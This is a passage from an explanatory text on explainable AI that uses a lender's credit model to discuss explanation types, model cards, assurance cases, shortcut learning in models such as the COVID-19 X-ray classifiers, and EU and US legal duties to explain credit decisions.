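The six types of explanation that Mittelstadt summarises come from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020). The ICO is the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection in the UK, and the guidance describes good practice and is not a statutory code. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, the part that defines the types, divides each one into a process side and an outcome side, which explains a particular decision. For the lender, the six types might look like this:

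| Type | Process side | Outcome side |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the vendor and lender made sure they could extract meaningful reasons from the model | Which inputs drove this applicant's score, in plain language |
| Responsibility | Who is accountable at each stage, including at the vendor | How to request a human review, whom to contact and how long it takes |
| Data | Where the training and test data came from, and who checked their quality | Which details about the applicant went into the score, and their sources |
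| Fairness | How the developer looked for bias, and what its tests found | Whether similar applicants received the same decision |
| Safety and performance | How the developer measured accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | Whether the system ran properly for this decision, with its error rates and uncertainty |
| Impact | How the lender assessed the effects on people, and when it will reassess them | What a refusal means for this applicant, and what might have changed it |

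Even if the vendor chose its training data with great care, the lender may still send it the wrong debt figure for one applicant.

Some types of explanation give little information about individual outcomes. The ICO acknowledges that responsibility is strictly about process, and includes the review procedure on the outcome side because people need it after a decision. It also accepts that an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy for an individual, so it asks for test results and a clear statement of uncertainty instead. An applicant who learns that the model is right 85% of the time still doesn't know whether it was right in their case.

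Assessing fairness takes evidence from more than one organisation. The ICO looks for fairness in the dataset, the design, the outcomes and the way staff use the system. The vendor knows most about the first two, and the lender knows most about how its loan officers treat the scores. The ICO also suggests a counterfactual test, which checks whether someone with similar characteristics but a different ethnicity would get the same decision. A model that doesn't use ethnicity as an input will pass this test for every applicant, even if it uses postcodes that closely track ethnicity. The lender would need results for each ethnic group to notice the problem.

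### Explanation accuracy and knowledge limits

The ICO's types mainly describe what an explanation should cover. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a complementary list of qualities in its report NISTIR 8312. In it, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose the following principles:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
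- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand them.
- **Explanation accuracy:** they correctly reflect how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy, another name for faithfulness, from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right. Suppose a clerk in the worked example enters the refused applicant's income as 400 thousand instead of 40 thousand. This raises z from −1.1 to 16.9, and the model predicts repayment with near certainty. SHAP would correctly report that income contributed +17.5 compared with the average applicant, so the explanation would be accurate even though the decision was wrong. An officer who saw such a large contribution would have a good chance of spotting the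 typing error. A correct decision with a false reason is harder to notice because nobody has cause to investigate a correct result.

Accuracy can also conflict with being meaningful. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscientist who describes a finding in full to a colleague but simplifies it for students. A refusal letter has to simplify too, so the lender should keep the fuller explanation in case somebody needs to check what the letter left out.

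The fourth principle concerns the system's behaviour as well as its explanations. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies birds. If someone submits a picture of an apple, the program should report that it found no bird, and if the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, it should report that instead of guessing a species. The credit model makes neither kind of report and returns a score for any three numbers. Its confidence is highest with the mistyped income, which is furthest from any normal case, so a limit on plausible incomes would catch the error but a rule that rejected low-confidence outputs would not.

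### What a model card contains

A purchaser might look for a model's limits in its model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed these documents, which are one or two pages long and have nine sections:

1. Model details, such as the developer, version, date and type of model
2. Intended use, including uses that are out of scope
3. Factors that may affect performance, such as groups of people or technical conditions
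4. Metrics, including any cut-off for decisions
5. Evaluation data
6. Training data
7. Quantitative analyses, which give the test results
8. Ethical considerations
9. Caveats and recommendations

Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results for combinations of groups as well as for each group. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were men in factory roles. Averages can hide a similar problem in a credit model. Suppose the error rate is 18% for young women and older men, and 2% for older women and young men. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 10% for women, men, the young and the old, and a card with only those figures would show no difference.

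A card can follow the format and still omit a lot. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a developer may be unable to describe its training data fully, and they don't ask companies to reveal proprietary methods. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) points out that the format has no security section and mentions security only as one of the risks under ethical considerations.

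NIST's draft of a newer template, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), sets out eight fields for a model, but the basic version requires only the one that identifies it. Test results are optional, although anyone may write a stricter version for a particular sector. The draft covers models and datasets but not whole AI systems, because methods for documenting systems are less mature. The lender's system includes the cutoff score for refusing a loan, the software that fills in the inputs, and the rules for overriding a score. The vendor's card won't describe these, so the lender has to document them itself.

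### Connecting the evidence to a claim

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system has some property, such as being safe or fair. Engineers first used such arguments for safety-critical technology. In the version that the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute recommend, an organisation starts with a broad goal and breaks it into specific claims. It then gives evidence for each claim, explains why the evidence supports the claim, and records its assumptions.

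The argument is easy to leave out because it often seems obvious. Suppose the lender claims that the model works well for applicants under 25 and cites a good test result for that age group in the vendor's card. The claim follows only if the vendor's young borrowers resemble the lender's. If the vendor tested the model on graduates with credit cards and the lender mostly finances cars for apprentices, the test result could be correct and still provide little evidence about the lender's applicants. Writing out the argument gives someone a chance to ask whether the two groups are similar enough.

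An example in the guidance shows why this step matters. It supports the claim that a system is robust with records that the developer trained it on deliberately difficult inputs. Those records would show that the developer tried to make the system robust, but not whether it succeeded, so a purchaser would also want to see results from testing the finished model on difficult inputs.

Whoever writes an assurance case usually wants the system approved, and can choose evidence that favours approval. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) describes a safeguard borrowed from the regulation of offshore oil rigs. The operator lists everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and explains how it will reduce the risk. An independent regulator then stress-tests the whole assessment and can demand changes. For less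 risky systems, Beaudouin and colleagues think an internal committee may be enough.

The lender could build its own case from the claims below. The third column is a test of whether the explanation supports the claim. An explanation that would look the same whether the claim was true or false doesn't support it.

| Claim | Explanation | What it would reveal if the claim were false | Independent test |
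|---|---|---|---|
| The score predicts repayment for the lender's applicants | Test results in the model card | Poor results for similar borrowers, or none at all | Score the lender's past loans and compare the scores with actual repayments |
| The stated reason drove the score | SHAP values or a counterfactual | A main reason that changes when the lender repeats the method | Change that input and query the model again |
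| The score used correct details | A list of the inputs and their sources | A debt or income that the applicant doesn't recognise | Compare a sample of inputs with the original documents |
| The model is no less accurate for some groups | Error rates for groups and combinations of groups | Higher error rates for some of them | Recalculate the rates from the lender's own loans |
| The system flags cases it cannot judge | Intended uses and stated limits | No rule for missing or extreme values | Submit such cases and see whether the model returns an ordinary score |
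| Someone can correct a wrong refusal | The review procedure | No reviewer with the power to change the decision | Send trial appeals that contain a known mistake |
| The lender has considered how refusals affect people | An impact assessment | Only general harms, with nothing about these customers | Interview a sample of refused applicants |

The independent test matters because the vendor produces many of these explanations and has an interest in making them look good. Some of the tests are quick. For example, a lender with query access can check a stated reason in seconds, but may have to wait years to learn whether borrowers repay.

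### How much several checks are worth

If a model passes several checks, the lender can have more confidence in it than if it passes only one. The added confidence should be smaller if the checks tend to miss the same faults.

Suppose the lender thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a serious fault. It runs three checks, each of which misses 30% of faulty systems and passes 90% of sound ones. These figures are invented, but they make the effect easy to see. Among 10,000 such systems, 2,000 would be faulty and 8,000 sound, and the checks would reduce them as follows:

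| Checks passed | Faulty systems left | Sound systems left | Chance that a remaining system is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| One | 600 | 7,200 | 7.7% |
| Two, independent | 180 | 6,480 | 2.7% |
| Three, independent | 54 | 5,832 | 0.9% |
| Three, with the same blind spot | 600 | 7,200 | 7.7% |

Checks are independent if, for a faulty system, missing the fault on one check doesn't make a miss on the next any more likely, and the same goes for false alarms on sound systems. The chance of a fault after three passes is then

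0.2 × 0.3³ / (0.2 × 0.3³ + 0.8 × 0.9³) ≈ 0.009

In the last row of the table, all three checks miss the same 600 faulty systems and reject the same sound ones. The lender has paid for the second and third checks but learns nothing from them beyond what it learned from the first.

Most real sets of checks would fall in between. Suppose each check misses 30% of faults overall, no check can detect one tenth of all faults, and the checks are independent for the rest. After three passes, the chance of a fault is 3.6%, about four times what it would be with full independence. Even a small share of faults that no check can detect can account for most of the remaining risk.

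More checks also produce more false alarms. With three independent checks, about 27% of sound systems fail at least one. But a model that passes two checks and fails one still has a 16% chance of being faulty, which is nearly as high as before the lender ran any checks. The lender needs to find out why the model failed, and shouldn't dismiss the failure because the other two checks passed.

When explanations share a blind spot, it is often because they rely on the same data. The vendor trained its model on people who received loans, so its records don't show whether the people whom lenders refused would have repaid. The accuracy figures in the model card and the error rates for each group both have this gap, as do SHAP values if their comparison group comes from the same records. The lender's own repayment records don't help much, because they also cover only people it approved. The lender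 could fill this gap by lending to a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse. This would probably lose some money, but it would test the model's predictions for those applicants.

Explanations that rely on similar methods can also miss the same faults. Agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP is weaker evidence than it seems if both tested the model on the same kinds of impossible applicants. A review of the training records, a set of direct queries and an inspection of original documents are more likely to miss different faults. Adding an explanation therefore helps most when it fails in different ways from the others. A lender will rarely know how often each check misses a fault, but it can ask which data, methods and people each check relied on and look for overlaps.

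### Overload, cost and upkeep

One objection to a large set of explanations is that nobody will read it. Beaudouin and colleagues warn that the detail an auditor needs could overwhelm someone making a decision. Their example is a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. Investigators would want a full record of the car's processing, but in the moment the driver only needs to know that the car hasn't detected the cyclist.

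The usual reply to concerns about overload is that an organisation can hold an explanation without showing it to everyone. The ICO tells organisations to choose among the six types according to the decision and the audience. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest separate versions for different readers, or a layered document that shows details only to those who ask for them. The loan officer might see the main reasons for a score and a warning if any input looks unusual, while the compliance officer can open the whole set. This deals with most of the overload, but Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that every extra version takes more work to write and maintain.

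Cost is a harder problem. Beaudouin and colleagues cite ICO research from 2019 in which cost and resources were the main reason for not providing explanations. They list seven kinds of cost:

- designing the explanations
- losing accuracy by choosing a simpler model
- creating and storing records of decisions
- revealing trade secrets
- conflicting with other aims, such as privacy or security
- having less freedom to decide differently in future
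- slowing down innovation

Some drawbacks of explanations can be large. Beaudouin and colleagues report that banks have held back from using better systems to detect money laundering partly because they could not explain them, while the authorities were seizing less than 1% of criminal transfers. Explaining a fraud detector in detail could also help criminals avoid it.

Several of these drawbacks are smaller for the lender. A record of one credit decision takes up little space, although the lender still has to protect the personal data in it and delete it when the law requires. The risk to trade secrets depends on the model. Phillips and colleagues point out that someone could combine many explanations to work out how a system operates, but four well-chosen queries would recover the three-input model's whole formula without any explanations. Beaudouin and colleagues observe that giving a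 reason commits an organisation to applying the same rule next time. This limits the lender's future freedom but partly benefits other people, since applicants may well value the consistency.

Beaudouin and colleagues conclude that an explanation is worth providing only if its total benefits to society exceed its costs, and that the benefits generally grow with the harm a system could cause. Recommending a television series needs very little explanation, while refusing a loan justifies much more. Even then, the lender can leave out explanations that don't support a claim it needs to make or that repeat a check it already has.

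Explanations also go out of date. Amironesei and Dunietz note that more detailed documents are harder to keep current. They recommend dividing documents into separately updatable parts, recording changes as they happen, and stating which version of the model each document describes. The table of claims makes updating easier because the lender can see which rows a change affects. If the vendor retrains the model, the lender has to repeat the tests of accuracy, reasons and group results, but the review procedure still applies. If the lender only raises the score it requires for a loan, the model ranks applicants as before, but the number of wrong refusals in each group may change.

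### Measuring gaps in a running system

Explanations can get worse even when nobody changes the model, because the cases it handles may change. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes a way to measure this decline, and uses the term "explainability debt" for the decisions that an organisation cannot explain to the standard it has set.

The main measure is the Explainability Debt Score. Each week, the organisation takes a sample of decisions and gives each explanation a quality score Q:

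Q = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × stability

Confidence is how much of the variation in the model's predictions comes from the eight inputs SHAP ranks highest. Consistency is how closely SHAP and LIME agree on the ranking of inputs. Stability is how similar the explanations for comparable decisions are from one week to the next. The debt score is the share of sampled decisions for which no available explanation reaches the quality threshold, which Pathak set at 0.75.

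TRACE has six other tools. One extends the trend in the debt score to predict when the score will cross a limit, and another checks every day whether the organisation can explain its riskiest decisions. The other four trace problems to changed inputs, ask experts whether they accept the explanations, send cases to human reviewers, and suggest repairs, from restricting the model's use to replacing it.

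Pathak tested TRACE for twelve months on one fraud detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day. The system's accuracy stayed at about 98%, while its debt score rose from 0.11 to 0.23. This suggests that an organisation could monitor accuracy closely and still not notice its explanations getting worse. Pathak attributes about two thirds of the rise in the debt score to changes in how often customers made transactions.

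The evidence for the forecasting tool is much weaker, because the published figures are inconsistent. Pathak reports that the debt score grew by 0.008 a week and that the tool predicted six months ahead that the score would pass the limit of 0.25 around week 50. But a rise from 0.11 to 0.23 over a year is only about 0.0024 a week. At the reported rate, the score would have risen from 0.17 in week 26 to the limit by about week 36. Pathak also describes a breach in week 52, when the score was 0.23, still below the limit.

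A similar problem affects the finding that 78% of the debt came from transactions above $10,000, which made up 12% of the total. If 23% of all decisions were in debt, 78% of those would be about 18% of all decisions, but only 12% involved large transactions. The figures make sense only as a description of the weekly sample, which deliberately oversampled large transactions. In that case, the 23% doesn't describe the system's decisions as a whole either.

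Pathak acknowledges that TRACE needs testing in other fields. The paper gives no results from the expert reviews, so it doesn't show whether people found the high-scoring explanations any more useful. TRACE's score also measures qualities such as agreement and stability, which an unfaithful explanation can have too. A lender could still use the basic idea with little effort. Every month, it could rerun its explanations on a random sample of recent applications and query the model directly to check that the stated reasons affect applicants' scores.

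## Using explanations to find errors in a model

Querying a model directly can confirm that an input affects the score, but not that the input is sensible to use. The model may depend on something unrelated to repayment.

This can happen through *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that was correlated with the right answer in its training data but has no real connection to it. Suppose the vendor combined loan records from two companies. One supplied mostly loans that went bad, and recorded borrowers' time in their current job in whole years. The other supplied mostly loans that borrowers repaid, and recorded time in job to the month. A model trained on these records could learn that a whole number of years is a bad sign. If the lender's software rounds everyone's time in job to the nearest year, the model will mark down every applicant.

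### Why ordinary tests miss shortcuts

The vendor's test would probably miss this fault, because the loans held back for testing came from the same two companies and the shortcut works on them too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built image datasets with this kind of flaw. In one version, a misleading feature, such as the strength of a watermark, matched the correct answer in 98% of the images. A model that used only this feature would score 98% on held-out images, or about four mistakes in 200, but only 50% on a test in which the feature was equally common in both classes.

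A held-out test can even lead a developer to choose the flawed model. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained sound classifiers in pairs. One learned to recognise birds from recordings that also contained wind, and the other from recordings without wind. They measured recall, the share of clips a model got right, averaged over birds and everything else. On held-out clips like the ones each had learned from, the first model's recall was 0.889 and the second's was 0.762. On clips without wind, the first model's recall fell to 0.713, slightly worse than the second's, though within the margin of error.

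### How a developer looks for a shortcut

Explanations can help because a strange reason may be visible even when the answer is correct. A developer can search for a shortcut in five steps:

1. Choose suspicious cases, such as confident mistakes, or correct answers on data from a source the developer has reason to distrust.
2. Inspect what drove those outputs.
3. Form a hypothesis that a test could prove wrong.
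4. Change the suspected feature and nothing else, and compare the effect with that of unrelated changes of the same size.
5. Remove the feature from the training data, or break its link with the answer, then retrain the model and test it on data from elsewhere.

In the loan example, the second step could easily go wrong because SHAP would show only that time in job matters a lot, which sounds reasonable. A graph of the score against time in job would be more useful, because it would show the score dipping at every whole year. The vendor could then change an applicant's time in job from 3 years to 3 years and 1 month. If the score jumped, the shortcut would be the obvious explanation. The vendor could round all its records to whole years, retrain the model and test it on a third company's loans. The lender could do the fourth step by querying the model, but could not do the fifth.

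### The COVID-19 X-ray models

In 2020, several research groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the models relied on shortcuts, because the groups had collected X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the sources to classify the images.

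DeGrave and colleagues trained the same kind of neural network on similar data. They used 408 positive X-rays from a public collection drawn from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. They also built a second dataset that seemed better controlled, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from one region of Spain.

The models had almost perfect AUCs of 0.995 and 0.992 on new images from the dataset they had learned from, but 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other dataset. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the models lost about half of their predictive performance at other hospitals. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers audited hundreds of slightly different models, so the result did not come from one unlucky training run.

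The drop could have had causes other than shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models, in case large networks were more prone to learn irrelevant details, but the drop remained. It also remained when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so it was unlikely that the models were failing just because the Spanish patients looked less ill.

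To find the shortcuts, the researchers made *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side, arrows added to the image, and the image's edges. The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces images, to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. The GAN changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, so the images did contain real signs of disease. But it also added and removed side markers and altered the image borders.

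These findings were only leads. The saliency maps came from a variant of Integrated Gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem gives reason not to use such attributions to predict what a change would do. The GAN had learned how the two sets of images differed, but the classifiers may not have used those differences. So the researchers edited the X-rays directly. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. The estimate for the positive patient fell only to about 99%, so other features of that image still supported a positive result. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. None had as large an effect in the positive image, and only four did in the negative one. In another negative X-ray, they moved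 the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, and the estimate rose from about 0.001% to 0.8%.

In this case, the test at other hospitals showed that something was wrong, the maps suggested what it was, and the edits confirmed it. The researchers had some advantages that many investigators lack. They had built the models themselves, had all the training data, and distrusted it from the start.

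DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing at new hospitals can miss some shortcuts. They trained some networks to recognise a patient's sex and others to recognise whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. Both kinds also worked well at new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a model could use sex as a shortcut and remain accurate at the new ones. They concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

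The problem extended beyond their replicas. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic, and gives shortcut learning as a major reason. Developers can sometimes catch the problem before they train their model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that check whether a single feature, such as image sharpness, is enough to separate positive from negative X-rays. Either sharpness or contrast alone was enough in COVIDx, an early open dataset, but neither was enough in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This kind of check doesn't require an explanation of the model, but it covers only the shortcuts that somebody thought to test for.

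### Experiments with planted faults

Nobody knows how many shortcuts the COVID-19 saliency maps failed to show, because there is no full list of what the models had learned. Other researchers have avoided this problem by planting a fault in a model and checking whether explanations reveal it.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned. In one test, the researchers replaced a model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In another, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. A saliency map that depends on the model should look very different after these changes. Maps made from simple gradients and from a method called GradCAM did. Maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM hardly changed when the weights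 were random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several layers, although the signs of the pixels' scores no longer matched the original.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that these results depend on the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Failing the 2018 test is therefore a reason for caution but doesn't prove that a method is useless. Passing is also only weak evidence that a method is useful, since a map can respond to the model's weights and still not help find a fault.

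Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted more realistic faults. They put every bird in their training images against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting model sorted empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Most of the attribution methods they tested, including LIME and SHAP, gave the background a lot of weight. The methods were much worse at revealing wrong labels on 10% of the training images. Their attribution maps for those images looked much the same whether the model had learned from the wrong label or the right one.

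The researchers in these experiments knew what they were looking for, but real investigators often don't. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the investigator does not already suspect. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a shortcut that always appeared with one particular class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

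When an image contained the tag, saliency maps from the faulty bone-age model matched an ideal map fairly well, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from a sound model, which ignored the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal map, so an investigator could easily have blamed the tag when it had no effect. The maps were unreliable for the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

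An investigator who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. The researchers concluded that the maps for such images give no clear warning. This conclusion is less secure than the others, because the maps from faulty and sound models did differ. For three of the four methods, their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, roughly weak on the study's own scale. In practice, though, an investigator has one model and no sound copy to compare it with.

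The study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts but not others. The median ratings for the faulty model were:

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
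| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people a little more doubtful, but a rating of 3 wouldn't stop a release. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model, and TCAV works only for concepts that the investigator has already named. Influential examples were even less useful than the table suggests, because people who saw them also gave the sound model a 3. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and reached the more hopeful conclusion that some may be effective.

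### What newer studies show

Researchers have recently tried to automate thinking of the shortcut, the step at which people had the most trouble. Bolaños and colleagues masked short segments of each recording to find the ones that most affected the classifier. They kept the top tenth and had six audio-language models describe those segments. Another language model then summarised the descriptions for each class, and the pipeline kept a concept only if at least three of the six audio models had produced it.

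The researchers planted five shortcuts, and the classifiers learned four of them. The pipeline clearly exposed three: laughter as a sign of applause, male speech as a sign of a car, and speech as a sign of running liquid. The fourth was wind as a sign of birds. The pipeline reported only a "continuous sound", though a person who listened to the clips might have worked out that it was wind. It never reported a planted sound for a classifier that had not learned to use it. But it listed "explosion" and "beep" for an applause classifier that was working correctly, apparently because the audio models had misidentified dense clapping and music that the masking had cut short. An investigator would have to spend time ruling out these false leads.

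Three out of four is a good result, but a clean report from the pipeline would still leave some doubt. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance of a shortcut. If the method finds 75% of shortcuts and never raises a false alarm, the chance after a clean report is still about 6%. The 75% figure is also very rough, because it is based on only four shortcuts.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applies a similar idea to text. A language model reads training examples and proposes suspicious patterns as short programs, such as a check for the word "never". The pipeline keeps the patterns that correlate with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites examples to remove each pattern while keeping the meaning, and the pipeline checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

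Ravuru and Srivastava trained two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same data to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. They then tested 10 suspicious patterns by removing each one. This changed BERT's predictions for 9 of the patterns but RoBERTa's for only 6, as RoBERTa ignored the patterns linked to contradiction. An analysis of the data alone would not have revealed this difference. On a different task, judging whether reviews were positive, the classifiers used none of the suspicious patterns, and correcting for them didn't help.

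Explanations can also help remove a shortcut. Delzer and Bender compared several ways to correct image classifiers, and those based on explanations generally did better. The most consistent one generates a counterfactual for each image, and a teacher judges whether the correct answer has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label, and the model learns to ignore the feature that changed. The teacher would normally be a human expert, and the work could take a lot of their time. Delzer and Bender also tested SpRAy, an automated tool that groups saliency maps to find a model's recurring strategies. It performed poorly in the cases where a developer most needs help, when the features were complex or few images went against the shortcut.

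These studies are recent, but most of the models in them are old. BERT and RoBERTa date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny compared with current language models. A large language model can also explain itself in words, which seems like an easier way to find a shortcut. *NeuroFaith* (2025) compared such explanations with the model's internal states on questions that require an intermediate step. In one example, the model correctly gave "Germany" as the answer and the film director Wim Wenders as the intermediate step, but the researchers found no trace of Wenders in the internal states they decoded. The decoding may have missed something, but a developer still shouldn't take a sensible explanation from a language model as evidence that it didn't use a shortcut.

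### Whether testing makes explanation unnecessary

Given these mixed results, a developer might reasonably spend the money on more testing instead. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) defends a similar view for medicine. A proper explanation of a recommendation relates it to causes, but medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, so verifying that a method works can matter more than explaining why. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

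In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe a general argument that a model's opacity makes no difference to whether it is reliable, and cite the philosopher Duede for this conclusion. A developer measures the model's error rate on cases that were not used to train it. If there are enough of these cases, and future cases come from the same distribution, the measured rate is a good estimate of the future one. This reasoning does not depend on how the model works. One could add that people usually want an explanation as a means to something else, such as accuracy or fairness, which a developer can often measure directly.

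The argument is valid when its conditions hold, but often they don't. The COVID-19 models had excellent results on held-out images, and those results were accurate for other images from the same sources. Huang and Grote acknowledge that models often do well in training and then fail in use, because circumstances have changed or because the model relied on a confounding feature. Large tests can also miss rare conditions. If a condition affects one case in 1,000, a random test of 2,000 cases has about a 14% chance of including none. The comparison with aspirin has a similar weakness, because the human body works in much the same way in every hospital, while the markers on X-rays vary.

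Testing at more sites would have caught many of the COVID-19 shortcuts, though perhaps not the use of a patient's sex. Even if a model stays accurate at every site, a shortcut can matter to anyone who cares about more than the overall error rate. A model that treats being male as a sign of COVID-19 will tend to miss the disease in women, and the overall rate won't show it. The developer could compare error rates for men and women, but it might not think to do so unless an explanation reveals that the model uses sex.

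In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it undermines how well the models work in new settings and how well clinicians make decisions with them. The need for explanation may also depend on what the model is allowed to do. In a 2025 review of the debate in medicine, Blackman found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations.

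Huang and Grote also describe a middle position, which they attribute to Freiesleben and Grote and to Baron. It holds that explanations are best used as a sanity check on the model, and that better data preparation or detecting unfamiliar inputs are more efficient ways to prevent failures. The planted-fault experiments mostly support this, because explanations are fairly good at confirming a visible shortcut that somebody already suspects, and much worse at showing that a model has none. The case for more efficient alternatives is also reasonable. The vendor in the loan example could have avoided the problem by recording time in job the same way for everyone, although it would first have needed to notice the inconsistency.

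### What explanations add to each kind of test

Held-out testing is easy and gives a good estimate of average performance on similar data. Explanations can give developers a reason to doubt that estimate before release, while they can still change the training data. Developers should inspect explanations of correct answers as well as mistakes, because a model that relies on a shortcut will get most held-out examples right.

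Testing a model at a new site catches shortcuts that stop working there, but the lower score doesn't show what the shortcut is. The developer might respond by collecting more data in the same way, which would preserve the shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset seemed much better controlled than their first, but models trained on it also did badly elsewhere. An explanation can identify the feature that the developer needs to remove. It can sometimes also reveal a shortcut that still works at the new site, which the test would miss.

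Monitoring a model in use covers real cases, including conditions that no test sampled. Its main weakness is delay, since a loan can take years to go bad, but explanations are available immediately. If a software update began rounding everyone's time in job to whole years, that input's average contribution to the scores would shift within days. A similar shift might have a harmless cause, such as more young people applying. The lender could check whether rounding was responsible by submitting the same applications with rounded and unrounded figures and comparing the scores.

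## Checking legal compliance with explanations

Suppose the lender finds no shortcuts in the model and uses it to refuse the applicant in the worked example. The lender must then give the applicant reasons. Which reasons it must give depends on where the applicant lives and how much the lender relied on the score.

### Which reasons the applicant can ask for

| Rule | When it applies | What the applicant can get |
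|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond, and a review |
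| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a high-risk system's output, with effects the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Regulation B | A refusal of credit or other adverse action, with or without a model | The specific principal reasons |

In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the EU closed most of a gap in the GDPR's rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The word "solely" had seemed to exempt a vendor that only calculates scores and leaves the decision to a lender. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), the rule now covers a score from an outside agency if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The vendor in the example may therefore owe the applicant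 an explanation even though the two have never dealt with each other.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could ask which procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to their data, and that the answer had to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

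The lender therefore couldn't meet this duty just by sending the applicant the formula for z, even though the formula describes the model completely. Telling the applicant that an extra 22 thousand in income would have led to approval is much closer to what the court had in mind.

A firm also cannot refuse to explain simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The EU's Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

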